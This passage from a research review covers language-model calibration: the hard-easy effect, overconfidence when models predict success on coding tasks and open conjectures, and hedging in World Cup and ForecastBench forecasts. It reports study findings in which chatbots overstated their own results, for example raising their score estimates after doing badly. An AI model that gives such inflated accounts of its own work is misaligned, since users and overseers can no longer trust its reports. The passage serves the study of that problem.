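Michael and colleagues did this with 11 models from 2024 and 2025, five of them reasoning models and six ordinary chat models. They registered their analysis plan in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their favoured answers and got 79% of them right. (Weighting the published results for each test by its number of questions gives 81% and 72%, which is lower but has the same nine-point gap.)

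The average hides large differences between the tests. The figures below are averages over the 11 models.

| Test | Task | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciQ | Science questions | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5.2 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12.4 |
| BoolQ | True/false trivia | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10.4 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25.4 |
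| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7.2 |
| HaluEval | Judging whether a supplied answer is right | 52.1% | 68.9% | +16.8 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest tests and overconfident on the other four. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have known about it in people since the 1970s.

Whether a test is hard depends on the model. On the same 86 logic puzzle questions, four models (o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) got at least 95% right, while the other seven averaged 37% right with a stated confidence of 78%. The smaller Llama model was overconfident by 55 points, with 34% right and a stated confidence of 89%. o3 was underconfident by 15 points, with 97% right and a stated confidence of 82%.

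### Guessing a stranger's age at death

Most tests differ from one another in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. In a typical question, the model guesses the age at death of an American man who has lived to at least 25. It then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Questions are easier when the margin is wider or the person has already reached an older age.

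The right probability comes from the US Social Security Administration's life tables. Let q_i be the probability that a person who reaches age i dies at that age. If the person has already reached age a, the chance of reaching age i is

S_i = (1 − q_a)(1 − q_(a+1)) … (1 − q_(i−1)).

The chance that a guess k is within r years of the right answer is the sum of S_i × q_i over all ages i from k − r to k + r. The researchers can therefore compare each stated probability with a known chance instead of a single outcome, which makes LifeEval unusually precise.

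The models' guesses were good. On average they were close enough 53.4% of the time, compared with 56.8% for the best possible guesses. The main errors were in the models' confidence. On average, they stated a 34.2% chance of being within one year, when the true chance was 9.6%, and an 80.5% chance of being within twenty years, when the true chance was 92.0%.

The models' confidence changed too little as the margin changed, so it was too high at the narrow margin and too low at the wide one. A curve that is only too narrow can't produce both errors. If the averages came from a single bell curve, the true chances would fit a standard deviation of about 12 years at either margin, while the stated chances would imply about 3 years at the narrow margin and 16 at the wide one.

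The models differed greatly in how much their confidence fell as difficulty rose. Michael and colleagues measured this by regressing overconfidence on difficulty, where difficulty is 1 minus the best achievable chance of success. A coefficient near 0 means confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and one near 1 means confidence doesn't respond to difficulty.

| Model | Type | Stated confidence | True chance | Hard-easy coefficient | Replies with strong signs of table recall |
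| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.05 | 71.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.09 | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 53.1% | 54.5% | 0.18 | 0.1% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.19 | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 63.6% | 53.8% | 0.19 | 34.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.33 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.60 | 0.0% |
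| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 63.7% | 53.3% | 0.78 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 72.0% | 53.5% | 0.87 | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 59.9% | 48.4% | 0.94 | 9.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 79.8% | 53.0% | 1.00 | 0.0% |

Reasoning models were much better calibrated. Their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models, and they had almost no overconfidence on average.

Part of this advantage may come from memorized life tables, which are public and were probably in the models' training data. Michael and colleagues had another model check each reply for signs of specific values from the tables, and it found strong signs in most replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found almost none in replies from the two Claude Sonnet models, yet their confidence was still far more responsive than that of most chat models. Working through a problem in writing therefore seems to help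 even when a model doesn't recall the tables, though the evidence least likely to reflect memory comes from two models made by one company.

### Is the hard-easy effect only noise?

Michael and colleagues consider regression to the mean the simplest explanation of the hard-easy effect. On this account, the effect doesn't require any bias towards high confidence. The argument runs as follows:

1. For each question, the model has some true chance p of being right, which is low for hard questions and high for easy ones.
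2. The model can't observe p. Its confidence depends on an imperfect signal of p, and so contains noise.
3. Because the signal is noisy, average confidence changes less than p does. A question that is much harder than usual looks only somewhat harder.
4. Average confidence is therefore above p on hard questions and below it on easy ones.

In symbols, let m be the average of p over all the questions, and let λ be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly confidence responds to p. Then

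average confidence at p = m + λ(p − m),

so overconfidence at p is (1 − λ)(m − p). Suppose m is 0.7 and λ is 0.5. On hard questions with p = 0.4, average confidence is 0.55, which is 15 points too high. On easy questions with p = 0.9, it is 0.8, which is 10 points too low. Over the whole test, the errors cancel out.

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show the hard-easy effect, because the effect concerns average confidence at a given difficulty, while calibration concerns how often answers are right at a given confidence. For a calibrated forecaster, λ equals r², where r is the correlation between confidence and p, so λ is below 1 unless the forecaster knows p exactly.

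*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) independently supports the premise that models get a poor signal of difficulty. It gave models problems from a graduate economics exam and asked them to rate the difficulty. The models could pick out the very hardest problems, but below that level their ratings barely tracked their success. Adding a red herring did the most damage on problems the models had rated easy.

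The LifeEval results also have about the right shape. The correlation between stated confidence and true chance averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Squaring these gives a predicted λ of 0.88 and 0.23. The observed values, which are 1 minus the average hard-easy coefficients, are 0.83 and 0.27. (The match is only rough, because these are averages over different models.)

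The chat models stated an average confidence of 66.5% when the true chance was 52.8%. Noise alone would not produce this gap, because the models' overconfidence on hard questions would cancel their underconfidence on easy ones.

A defender of the argument can reply that a model's confidence may regress towards its success rate on the questions it usually gets, which are easier than LifeEval's. The fitted results are compatible with this, since the chat models switch from overconfidence to underconfidence where the best achievable chance is about 75%. But experience with easier questions can't fully explain the models' confidence, which varies widely even on identical material. On HaluEval, where every model judged the same supplied answers and 52% of them were right, o3 gave an average probability of 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 96%. Differences in training are the most likely cause of that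 gap.

The word "noise" is also misleading because it suggests that information was missing. Every LifeEval prompt stated the margin, and it takes no special knowledge to see that a guess is more likely to be within twenty years than within one. Claude Haiku 3's confidence averaged about 80% and hardly changed with difficulty, while the reasoning models adjusted their confidence when given the same prompts. For the weakest models, at least, confidence stayed flat because they failed to use the information in the question.

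### Questions that nobody could answer

If overconfidence always grew with difficulty, it would be worst on unanswerable questions. ConfidenceBench, the test of 15 models by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, includes 50 of these, such as what colour a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid was on a particular day. Each question has four options, so a guess has about a 25% chance of being correct.

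On these questions, which should have been the hardest, the better models usually stated 25% and were right more often than that, so they were slightly underconfident. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the most overconfident model in the study, was slightly underconfident. This fits the economics exam, where models could recognise the very hardest problems. Models may be better at recognising that a question is impossible than at judging how hard an answerable one is.

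The other 150 questions have answers that a model could work out or recall. Some involve following a marble through a series of movements, some require precise arithmetic, and some ask for a particular word in a well-known book. Nearly all the models did well on the arithmetic and were well calibrated on it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was an exception. Over the whole test, it nearly always stated either about 25% or something between 80% and 100%, and its Brier score was 0.367. Most of its miscalibration came from overconfidence on the marble and book questions. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25%.

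The strongest models scored far better. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the answers right, and both it and Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 70.5% right and had a Brier score of 0.105. One person is too few to represent human performance, but the comparison shows that overconfidence on hard questions isn't inevitable for a language model.

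More reasoning did not consistently improve GPT-5's Brier score, which was 0.141 at the low reasoning setting, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at the high setting (lower is better). Because the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, these results don't establish that reasoning improved calibration.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

A model may also be more confident in an answer because the answer is its own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this by presenting the same answer either as the model's own reply or in the user's message, then asking the model how likely the answer was to be right.

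Six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own. Flattery of the user would have the opposite effect. On MMLU, their confidence rose by an average of 18 points when they stated a percentage and 27 points when they chose from verbal labels such as "somewhat high". GPT-5.2's confidence rose by 11 and 22 points, respectively.

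The researchers tested all four options for each question, so most of the answers presented as the model's own were wrong ones that it might never have chosen. Exactly one option is right, so the four probabilities should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the average totals for the six open models ranged from about 198% to 315% when the answers were presented as the model's own, and from 135% to 243% when they were presented as the user's. Attribution therefore explains only part of the excess, and the models also tended to accept any answer they were shown.

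The same tendency may have affected the HaluEval results. For that test, Michael and colleagues told each model that the supplied answer was its own earlier one, although half of the answers were deliberately false.

Models can also overestimate their score on a whole test. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which Trent Cash, Danny Oppenheimer and colleagues asked people and four chatbots to estimate their scores before and after taking tests. Both groups predicted too high. Afterwards the people lowered their estimates, while the chatbots, if anything, raised theirs. On average, Gemini predicted that it would recognise 10.03 of 20 sketches, recognised 0.93, and then estimated that it had recognised 14.40. The researchers collected the data over two years from successive versions of the chatbots, so the result doesn't depend on a single release, but all of those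 versions are now old.

### Predicting success on software tasks

Many people now use language models as agents, which carry out a task in many steps by running commands and editing files. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran three such agents on 100 difficult programming tasks. At several points, they had a separate copy of the same model estimate the agent's chance of success. These copies could read files but not run tests.

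| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Estimate a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Estimate halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Estimate three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Estimate from the finished code | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Estimate from the finished code, after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

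Nearly every estimate is far too high. The exception is Claude Opus 4.5, which was underconfident by 10 points at the three-quarter mark. Its estimate then rose to 61% when given the finished code. Code looks more promising once it is finished, whether or not it is right. During the work, estimates fell by about the same amount for successes as for failures, so the drop did little to predict the outcome.

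The estimates also ranked tasks poorly. AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.64 for every model at every stage (chance is 0.5). All three models had a slightly higher AUROC before the work than after it, but the differences were too small to be statistically significant with 100 tasks.

Favouritism towards the model's own work doesn't explain these results. In a smaller comparison on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own code an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own code 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models may have rated GPT's code higher partly because it was better, since GPT solved more of the full set of tasks. All four averages were much too high.

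Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found overconfidence in a wider range of models and on easier tasks. They asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict whether they could solve each of 1,140 short programming problems. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at ranking the problems by how likely they were to solve them. Overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose in the Claude family, but showed no trend in the other two.

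Some models became less overconfident after seeing their past failures, but all remained overconfident. Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine paid programming contracts, with a penalty for failure, and let it see its earlier results. They arranged the tasks so that the model could solve half of them on average, and the prompt warned that past failures were a sign of overconfidence. On the ninth contract, every model's average prediction was still above 50%. The Claude Sonnet models' estimates fell somewhat, while GPT-4.1's barely changed.

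Barkan and colleagues found that on longer tasks, with up to 70 steps, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.5's estimates instead fell until the code was finished. The studies used different models and tasks, and Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work for its estimate, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy that was observing. If models assign higher confidence to their own replies, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, the working agent would tend to give the higher estimate.

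Reasoning models were no better than the others at these predictions, although they did better in LifeEval. A likely reason is that a model can work out a life expectancy step by step, but there is no comparable way to calculate the chance that a long programming task will succeed.

### Eighty-seven open conjectures

ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, the most recent model in these studies, was among the most overconfident. Khaitan and colleagues calculated that its probabilities implied it would solve about 54 of the 87 open conjectures, but it solved nine.

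The true gap may be even larger, because the model had more time than it expected to need. It chose problems that it thought it could settle in one or two focused sessions, but it could work on them until 1 September, almost three weeks after it made the forecasts. It could also search the literature, run computations and use parallel copies of itself to check its work. However, it listed only problems that it rated at 50% or more, so the study did not measure its calibration on problems it considered unpromising.

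Khaitan and colleagues report that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction for a full proof. It estimated a 90% chance of solving one problem, then reduced the problem to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove. Similarly, in the programming results, a plausible approach or tidy code raised confidence too much.

The model's ranking of the problems was more useful than its probabilities. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or higher (24%) and 5 of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician with time for 17 problems would have done better with the model's top 17 than with 17 chosen at random. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because a random ranking would put at least four of the nine successes in the top 17 about 7% of the time. Five of the nine successes also came from just two arguments, so the evidence is weaker than nine independent successes would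 provide.

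## Overconfidence and hedging in forecasts of real events

Questions about the future test calibration better than quiz questions do, because the answers can't be in the model's training data. A model that gives 95% to the winner of an old match may have memorised the result, whereas a forecast made before the 2026 World Cup final had to come from weighing up the teams.

Many studies test models on events that are already over. They choose events from after the end of the model's training data and hide search results from after the forecast date, but some later information still gets through. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report on a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater, estimated that about 1.65% of search results gave away later information. The effect on that system was small, since dropping every response that an automatic check had flagged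 only raised the Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. But such leaks tend to hide overconfidence, because near-certainty is justified when the answer is in the prompt. Studies that record each forecast before the event avoid this problem.

### The market as a yardstick

Real events have no table of correct probabilities like the life tables behind LifeEval, so the nearest substitute is a market price. Suppose a bookmaker offers decimal odds of 1.60 on the home team, 4.00 on a draw and 6.00 on the away team, so that a winning $1 bet on the home team returns $1.60. The reciprocals of the odds are 0.625, 0.250 and 0.167, which add up to 1.042. The excess over 1 is the bookmaker's margin. Dividing each reciprocal by the total gives probabilities of 60%, 24% and 16%.

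A market price also shows how predictable an event was when the model made its forecast. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, introduced Prophet Arena, a test that uses live prediction markets. They point out that the same event may be very uncertain a week ahead and almost settled a few hours before it ends, so a Brier score means little without a baseline from the same moment. In their data, several models did better than the market long before an event, but the market overtook them as the event approached because its prices adjusted to news faster.

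Markets have a favourite-longshot bias, meaning that longshots win less often than their odds imply and favourites win more often. Dividing the implied probabilities by their total doesn't remove this bias, because this lowers them all by the same proportion. In the example above, the true chances might be 63%, 24% and 13%. The slightly hedged betting market for Italian football discussed earlier shows a mild form of it. A model that gives favourites higher probabilities than the market does is therefore not necessarily overconfident, and a model that copies the market will also copy some of its hedging.

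### Four agents and 104 matches

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) describes WC2026-Agents, a test in which four chatbots with web search forecast each of the tournament's 104 matches about 24 hours before kick-off. No current model could have seen the results beforehand. Each chatbot gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss after 90 minutes, and could bet up to $100 of pretend money.

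The four agents had the same top pick in 92% of the matches, and none had a better Brier score than the market over the whole tournament. (The score here adds up the squared errors for all three outcomes, so a forecaster who always gives each outcome a third gets 0.667.)

| Forecaster | Accuracy of top pick | Brier score | ECE of top pick | Bets against the market's favourite | Return on money staked |
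| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.4% | 0.4705 | 0.116 | 58% | −18.1% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 68.3% | 0.4729 | 0.111 | 36% | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4% | 0.4828 | 0.068 | 14% | +3.7% |
| Grok | 68.3% | 0.4706 | 0.097 | 5% | +10.3% |
| Market | 68.3% | 0.4688 | not given | – | – |

The market's lead was tiny. Claude and Grok had slightly better log scores than the market, and every agent except Gemini had a slightly better Brier score in the knockout rounds.

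All four agents were underconfident. Their top picks won more often than their probabilities implied, and the market's top picks did too. Teams with a market probability of about 48% won 62% of the time, and those at about 62% won 78% of the time. Only heavy favourites, at about 81%, won roughly as often as the market implied.

Ding and colleagues don't list the agents' average confidence, but it can be estimated from their other figures. Their plot shows that the agents were underconfident. If this is true in every confidence bin, the expected calibration error (ECE) equals accuracy minus average confidence. Average confidence in the top pick would then be about 55% for Claude, 57% for ChatGPT, and 59% for Gemini and Grok.

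Betting $100 on the market's favourite in every match would have made $1,041, a return of 10.0%. With a bookmaker's margin of about 5%, that return means favourites won roughly 15% more often than the odds implied. Since 68.3% of favourites won, the market must have given them about a 60% chance on average. The agents therefore gave favourites no higher a chance than the market did, and Claude probably gave them a lower one.

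This hedging may explain some of the losing bets. The odds above imply market probabilities of 60%, 24% and 16%. Suppose a model gives 55%, 25% and 20% instead. By the model's numbers, a dollar on the favourite returns 0.55 × 1.60 = $0.88 on average, and a dollar on the underdog returns 0.20 × 6.00 = $1.20. The bet on the underdog looks profitable only because the model has moved some probability away from the favourite. Claude, with the lowest average confidence, bet against the market's favourite most often and lost 24% on those bets. Grok rarely bet against the favourite. Hedging would produce this pattern, but four agents are too few to prove the link.

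The flat strategy earned more money than any agent, though Grok's rate of return was about the same. Grok earned less, $650, because it staked $6,305 while the flat strategy staked $10,400.

### How solid is the underconfidence?

With 104 matches, the 95% margin of error on accuracy is about 9 points. The gaps for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok are slightly larger than that, and Gemini's is smaller. The four gaps also aren't independent, because the agents nearly always picked the same team.

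The match results reported by *WC2026-Agents* and *LLM-SoccerArena* also seem inconsistent. Both papers cover the same 104 matches and count only the first 90 minutes. *LLM-SoccerArena* reports that 27.9% of the matches, or 29, were draws. *WC2026-Agents* reports that the market's favourite won 71, which leaves only four wins for underdogs, while ChatGPT's probabilities implied about 20. Four is hard to believe even in a good tournament for favourites, unless a draw was sometimes the most likely outcome. One of the two datasets probably contains errors, or they record some results differently.

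No model in *LLM-SoccerArena* picked the right outcome more than 63.7% of the time. Half of the forecasts in that study came from models without web search, so their accuracy isn't strictly comparable with that of the agents in WC2026-Agents. But if those agents were really right about 62% of the time, their underconfidence would be only 3 to 7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

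*LLM-SoccerArena* found no consistent bias, but it averaged the probabilities of seven models before checking calibration, which can hide overconfidence in individual models. It can't have hidden much here, because the models gave such similar probabilities. Their average correlation was 0.943, and the average forecast had a Brier score only 0.0047 better than a typical model's, which corresponds to individual models differing from the group average by about 4 percentage points on each outcome. Draws had an average forecast probability of 24.7% and occurred in 27.9% of matches, a difference that chance could easily explain.

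### Scorelines and whole tournaments

Two other World Cup studies asked for exact scores. In *AI World Cup 2026*, Shianifar and Faiud (2026) had ten assistants predict the entire tournament before it began and give a confidence value for each of the 72 group matches. Their average confidence was 66.7%, and they predicted the correct outcome 59.7% of the time. Half the assistants, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and both versions of GPT-5.5, had an average confidence within 4 percentage points of their accuracy. Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen had an average confidence 9 to 14 points above their accuracy.

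This number is ambiguous in the same way as KalshiBench's, though at face value it shows moderate overconfidence in half the models. Each assistant gave one confidence value alongside a predicted scoreline, an outcome and a winner. If the value referred to the exact scoreline, which was right only 10.1% of the time, the models were overconfident by 57 points. Shianifar and Faiud warn against treating the number as a test of calibration. The comparison between assistants is more informative. Those with higher average confidence were no more accurate (the correlation was −0.06).

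In *Information Specialization and Constrained Synthesis in Multi-Agent LLM Forecasting*, Varghese, Bickmann and Sandmann (2026) avoided the ambiguity by asking for the probability of each of three likely scorelines. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro forecast the last 56 matches in several roles and told it not to use betting odds. One agent relied on statistics, another on team news, and a third combined their forecasts.

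| Forecaster | Probability given to its three scorelines | How often one of them was right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statistics agent | 38.2% | 35.7% |
| News agent | 38.6% | 41.1% |
| Combining agent | 39.3% | 32.1% |
| Betting market | 35.9% | 41.1% |

All three agents gave slightly more probability to their favourite scorelines than the market did. The combining agent looks overconfident by 7 points, but with only 56 matches the margin of error is about 13 points. It was also the most confident agent and had the fewest hits, which is consistent with a known risk of combining nearly identical opinions. The statistics and news agents shared at least two of their three scorelines in 50 of the 56 matches, so their agreement added little evidence.

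Agreement between different companies' models has the same weakness. Before the tournament, *LLM-SoccerArena* asked for the winner of each group under 28 combinations of model, search access and prompt. All 28 predicted that Portugal would win Group K, but Colombia won it. *WorldCupArena* (2026) also found that models could all be wrong about the same favourite. In *WorldCup Arena* (2026), a separate study with a nearly identical name, a majority vote among six models did no better than the models did individually.

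### Forecasts that improve when pushed outward

Alur and colleagues provide the best evidence that models hedge. They noticed that models were too cautious, for instance giving about 60% to events that should have been given 85%. In their forecasting system, ten agents each search the news and forecast a yes/no event, a supervising agent looks into their disagreements, and a formula then moves the final probability away from 50% to correct for this caution.

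The formula multiplies the log-odds by √3, about 1.73, a value that other researchers had proposed for combining human forecasts. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions from prediction markets and public data series, this lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. (The second figure is also the score of the full system, so it may include the supervisor's contribution. The supervisor alone reached 0.1125, which would leave an improvement of about 4% for the formula instead of nearly 6%.)

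The multiplier that worked best on these questions was even larger, at 2.27. It works like a calibration slope with the intercept fixed at zero, so it indicates strong hedging.

| Original forecast | After multiplying log-odds by √3 | After multiplying by 2.27 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 67% | 72% |
| 70% | 81% | 87% |
| 80% | 92% | 96% |
| 90% | 98% | 99% |

Most of the gain came from forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%. This is partly arithmetic, since forecasts near 50% hardly move and those near 0% or 100% have little room to move.

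Alur and colleagues chose √3 in advance rather than tuning it to the results. They also fitted a correction on a different set of forecasting questions and applied it to this set, which gave a score of 0.1104. That is still better than no correction, so the hedging wasn't limited to one set of questions.

But the same treatment also improved human forecasts. The comparison used the median forecast on each question from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The best multiplier for these medians was 1.72. The system hedged more than the superforecasters, but much of its apparent hedging was common to both.

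### Where pushing outward fails

A year later, researchers from the same lab found the opposite with a newer model. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied the √3 formula to forecasts that GPT-5.1 made with news search on 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. The formula worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

This result is consistent with GPT-5.1 being overconfident, calibrated or slightly hedged, because the formula can overshoot. If a model assigns 80% to events that happen 84% of the time, its forecasts are slightly hedged, but the formula moves them to 92%, which is further from the true rate. For forecasts of 80%, the formula helps only if the events happen more than about 86% of the time, which corresponds to a calibration slope of about 1.3. The result therefore suggests that GPT-5.1's slope was below roughly 1.3,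 far from the earlier system's 2.27.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested corrections to two models' forecasts on 400 ForecastBench questions. A fitted correction gave small gains for Kimi K2.5 and no clear gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Such a correction can move probabilities in either direction, so we can't tell from the gain whether Kimi's forecasts were hedged or overconfident. Murphy also tried pulling Gemini's averaged forecasts towards 50%. When the strength of the pull was fitted to the data, it came out as zero, which is evidence against marked overconfidence.

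Prophet Arena reports similar findings for models from 2025. On 1,367 events that ended before 11 October 2025, Yang and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.041 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.042 for GPT-5, 0.043 for Grok 4, 0.060 for Llama 4 Scout and 0.067 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 0.069 for the market. These are good results, but the models had access to market prices when they made their forecasts. The set also contains about 53 yes/no questions per event, often like "Will this team win the championship?", where most answers must be no. A model can get a low ECE on these questions by giving most teams a probability near zero. The published averages don't show whether the remaining errors came from forecasts that were too extreme or too cautious.

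Other forecasting studies do report overconfidence. On KalshiBench, all five models were overconfident after the correction made earlier. *FOReCAst* (2025), a benchmark that scores confidence as well as predictions, found that models at the time struggled with both. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments for AI systems, but Alur and colleagues note that only 48 questions in its benchmark series allowed a comparison with people. That is too few for a useful calibration curve.

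Training can also make a language model's probabilities far more extreme, so no single conclusion about forecasts holds for all language models. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes models trained on forecasting questions and rewarded based on what happened. With a standard training method, 39.3% of one model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. The model gave a probability of zero to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, which was unlikely but clearly possible. With a modified method, only 7.9% of forecasts were in those ranges.

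### Search and market prices

Web search is one plausible reason for the disagreement, since a model with current news has better grounds for its forecasts. Alur and colleagues ran their system with and without search on live prediction markets, hiding the prices in both cases. On the 64 markets that closed during the study, the Brier score was 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it.

The second figure is worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, so the forecasts made without search were severely overconfident. To see what this says about their spread, write each corrected forecast as

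50% + s × (original forecast − 50%).

When the Brier score is above 0.25, the best value of s must be below one half, so the forecasts should have been less than half as far from 50% as they were. The system's √3 formula may have made this worse, since it pushes forecasts away from 50% whether or not they are well informed. The sample of 64 markets is small, but the same system was hedged with news on one set of questions and far too extreme without news on another.

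A forecasting agent can become more confident as it gathers evidence without becoming more accurate. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracked the probabilities of two agents as they gathered evidence on 229 ForecastBench questions. One agent's average confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9%, while its Brier score got slightly worse, from 0.176 to 0.183. A calibrated forecaster's score should improve as its confidence rises, so this agent moved toward overconfidence. The other agent's score on the same questions improved from 0.200 to 0.160.

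Search made a smaller difference in football. It lowered the average Brier score in *LLM-SoccerArena* from 0.535 to 0.512, and *WorldCupArena* found no consistent benefit. Both results concern overall accuracy and do not isolate the effect of search on calibration.

Seeing a market price should also limit overconfidence, because a model that stays near a reasonable price can't be far wrong. In WC2026-Agents, each agent's probability that the first-named team would win correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99. Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast, ChatGPT in 92% and Gemini in 12%. Gemini had the smallest calibration gap on its top picks but the worst Brier score. It seems to have made more confident forecasts than the market without adding information, although one agent in one tournament is weak evidence.

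Murphy compared Kimi K2.5's forecasts with and without the market price in the prompt. Correcting the forecasts for miscalibration improved the model's score by 0.72 points on a 100-point scale when the prompt included the price, and by 1.48 points when it didn't. So there was about twice as much miscalibration to correct without the price.

### Averaging, prompts and difficulty

The AIA system's forecasts were averages of ten runs, and averaging produces hedging even when each run is calibrated. Suppose two runs on the same question have a correlation of ρ across questions. Averaging K runs reduces the spread of the forecasts but leaves their covariance with the outcomes unchanged. The slope of outcomes on forecasts therefore rises by a factor of

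K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

This slope uses probabilities instead of log-odds but is interpreted the same way. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1.82, which is large enough that averaging the forecasts of a clearly overconfident model can produce a hedged forecast.

Averaging runs can explain a little hedging, but far less than a multiplier of 2.27, because the runs agreed closely. The AIA system's Brier score improved from 0.1182 for a single run to 0.1140 for the average of ten, which implies that runs on the same question differed with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If the forecasts had a standard deviation of about 30 points across questions, the correlation between runs was about 0.95, and averaging accounts for a factor of only 1.05. The same calculation for GPT-5.1, using the ten-run results of Yuan and colleagues, gives a factor of about 1.12.

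Averaging may explain more in the human comparison. Superforecasters work separately and have different information, so their forecasts vary more than repeated runs of one program, and combining them should produce more hedging. The studies don't report calibration slopes for single runs and for averages of the same runs, which would test this directly. Yuan and colleagues describe their √3 test as using an average of several runs, but its starting score exactly matches that of a single run. If the test did use a single run, the newer test differed from the original in averaging as well as in its model and questions.

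Prompt wording has had more direct tests and seems to matter little. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, changing whether the prompt asked for the score or the probabilities first changed the Brier score by less than 0.001. Yang and colleagues found calibration stable when they varied the prompt. Alur and colleagues found prompt changes largely ineffective at fixing the hedging. None of these tests covers an ambiguous instruction like KalshiBench's.

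Another possible explanation is the hard-easy effect, in which models hedge on predictable events and are overconfident on uncertain ones. It fits the ForecastBench result, since a superforecaster score of 0.111 shows that many of those questions were fairly predictable. It doesn't fit the World Cup result, where forecasts were most underconfident for close matches and about right for one-sided ones. A proper test would compare one model's calibration on easy and hard questions from the same source, with the same access to news.

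Newer models may also hedge less, which would explain the two Bridgewater results. But no study here compares the slopes of an older and a newer model on the same questions under the same conditions, so the effect of model generation is untested.

### When the events themselves run to form

The two main findings of hedging come from the World Cup, where the market looked underconfident along with the agents, and ForecastBench, where the superforecasters looked hedged along with the system. When models and independent human forecasts err in the same direction, the most likely reason is the particular set of events they forecast. Favourites may have done unusually well at that World Cup, or the ForecastBench questions may have turned out more predictable than anyone could have known.

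Counting more events from the same period doesn't necessarily fix this, because they can share a cause. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) illustrates this with a series of coin flips. A hidden fair toss first decides whether every coin in the series has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of landing heads. A forecaster who doesn't know the result should give each flip a 50% chance of heads, for an expected log score of 0.693 per flip (lower is better). A forecaster who always gives heads a two-thirds chance has an expected score of 0.637 if the coins favour heads and 0.868 if they favour tails, an average of 0.752.

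An overconfident forecaster does worse on average than a calibrated one. But in any one long series of coin flips, either a forecaster who committed to heads or one who committed to tails will almost certainly beat the calibrated forecaster. A single tournament can therefore make a calibrated model look underconfident, and its leaderboard can rank an overconfident model first.

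## Intervals that are too narrow

Researchers usually ask a language model for a range to find out how uncertain it is about a quantity, such as next month's sales or the number of people with a disease, because a single probability can't express this uncertainty. The range should contain the true value with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In most studies, the models' ranges miss the true value much too often.

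### Coverage and the Winkler score

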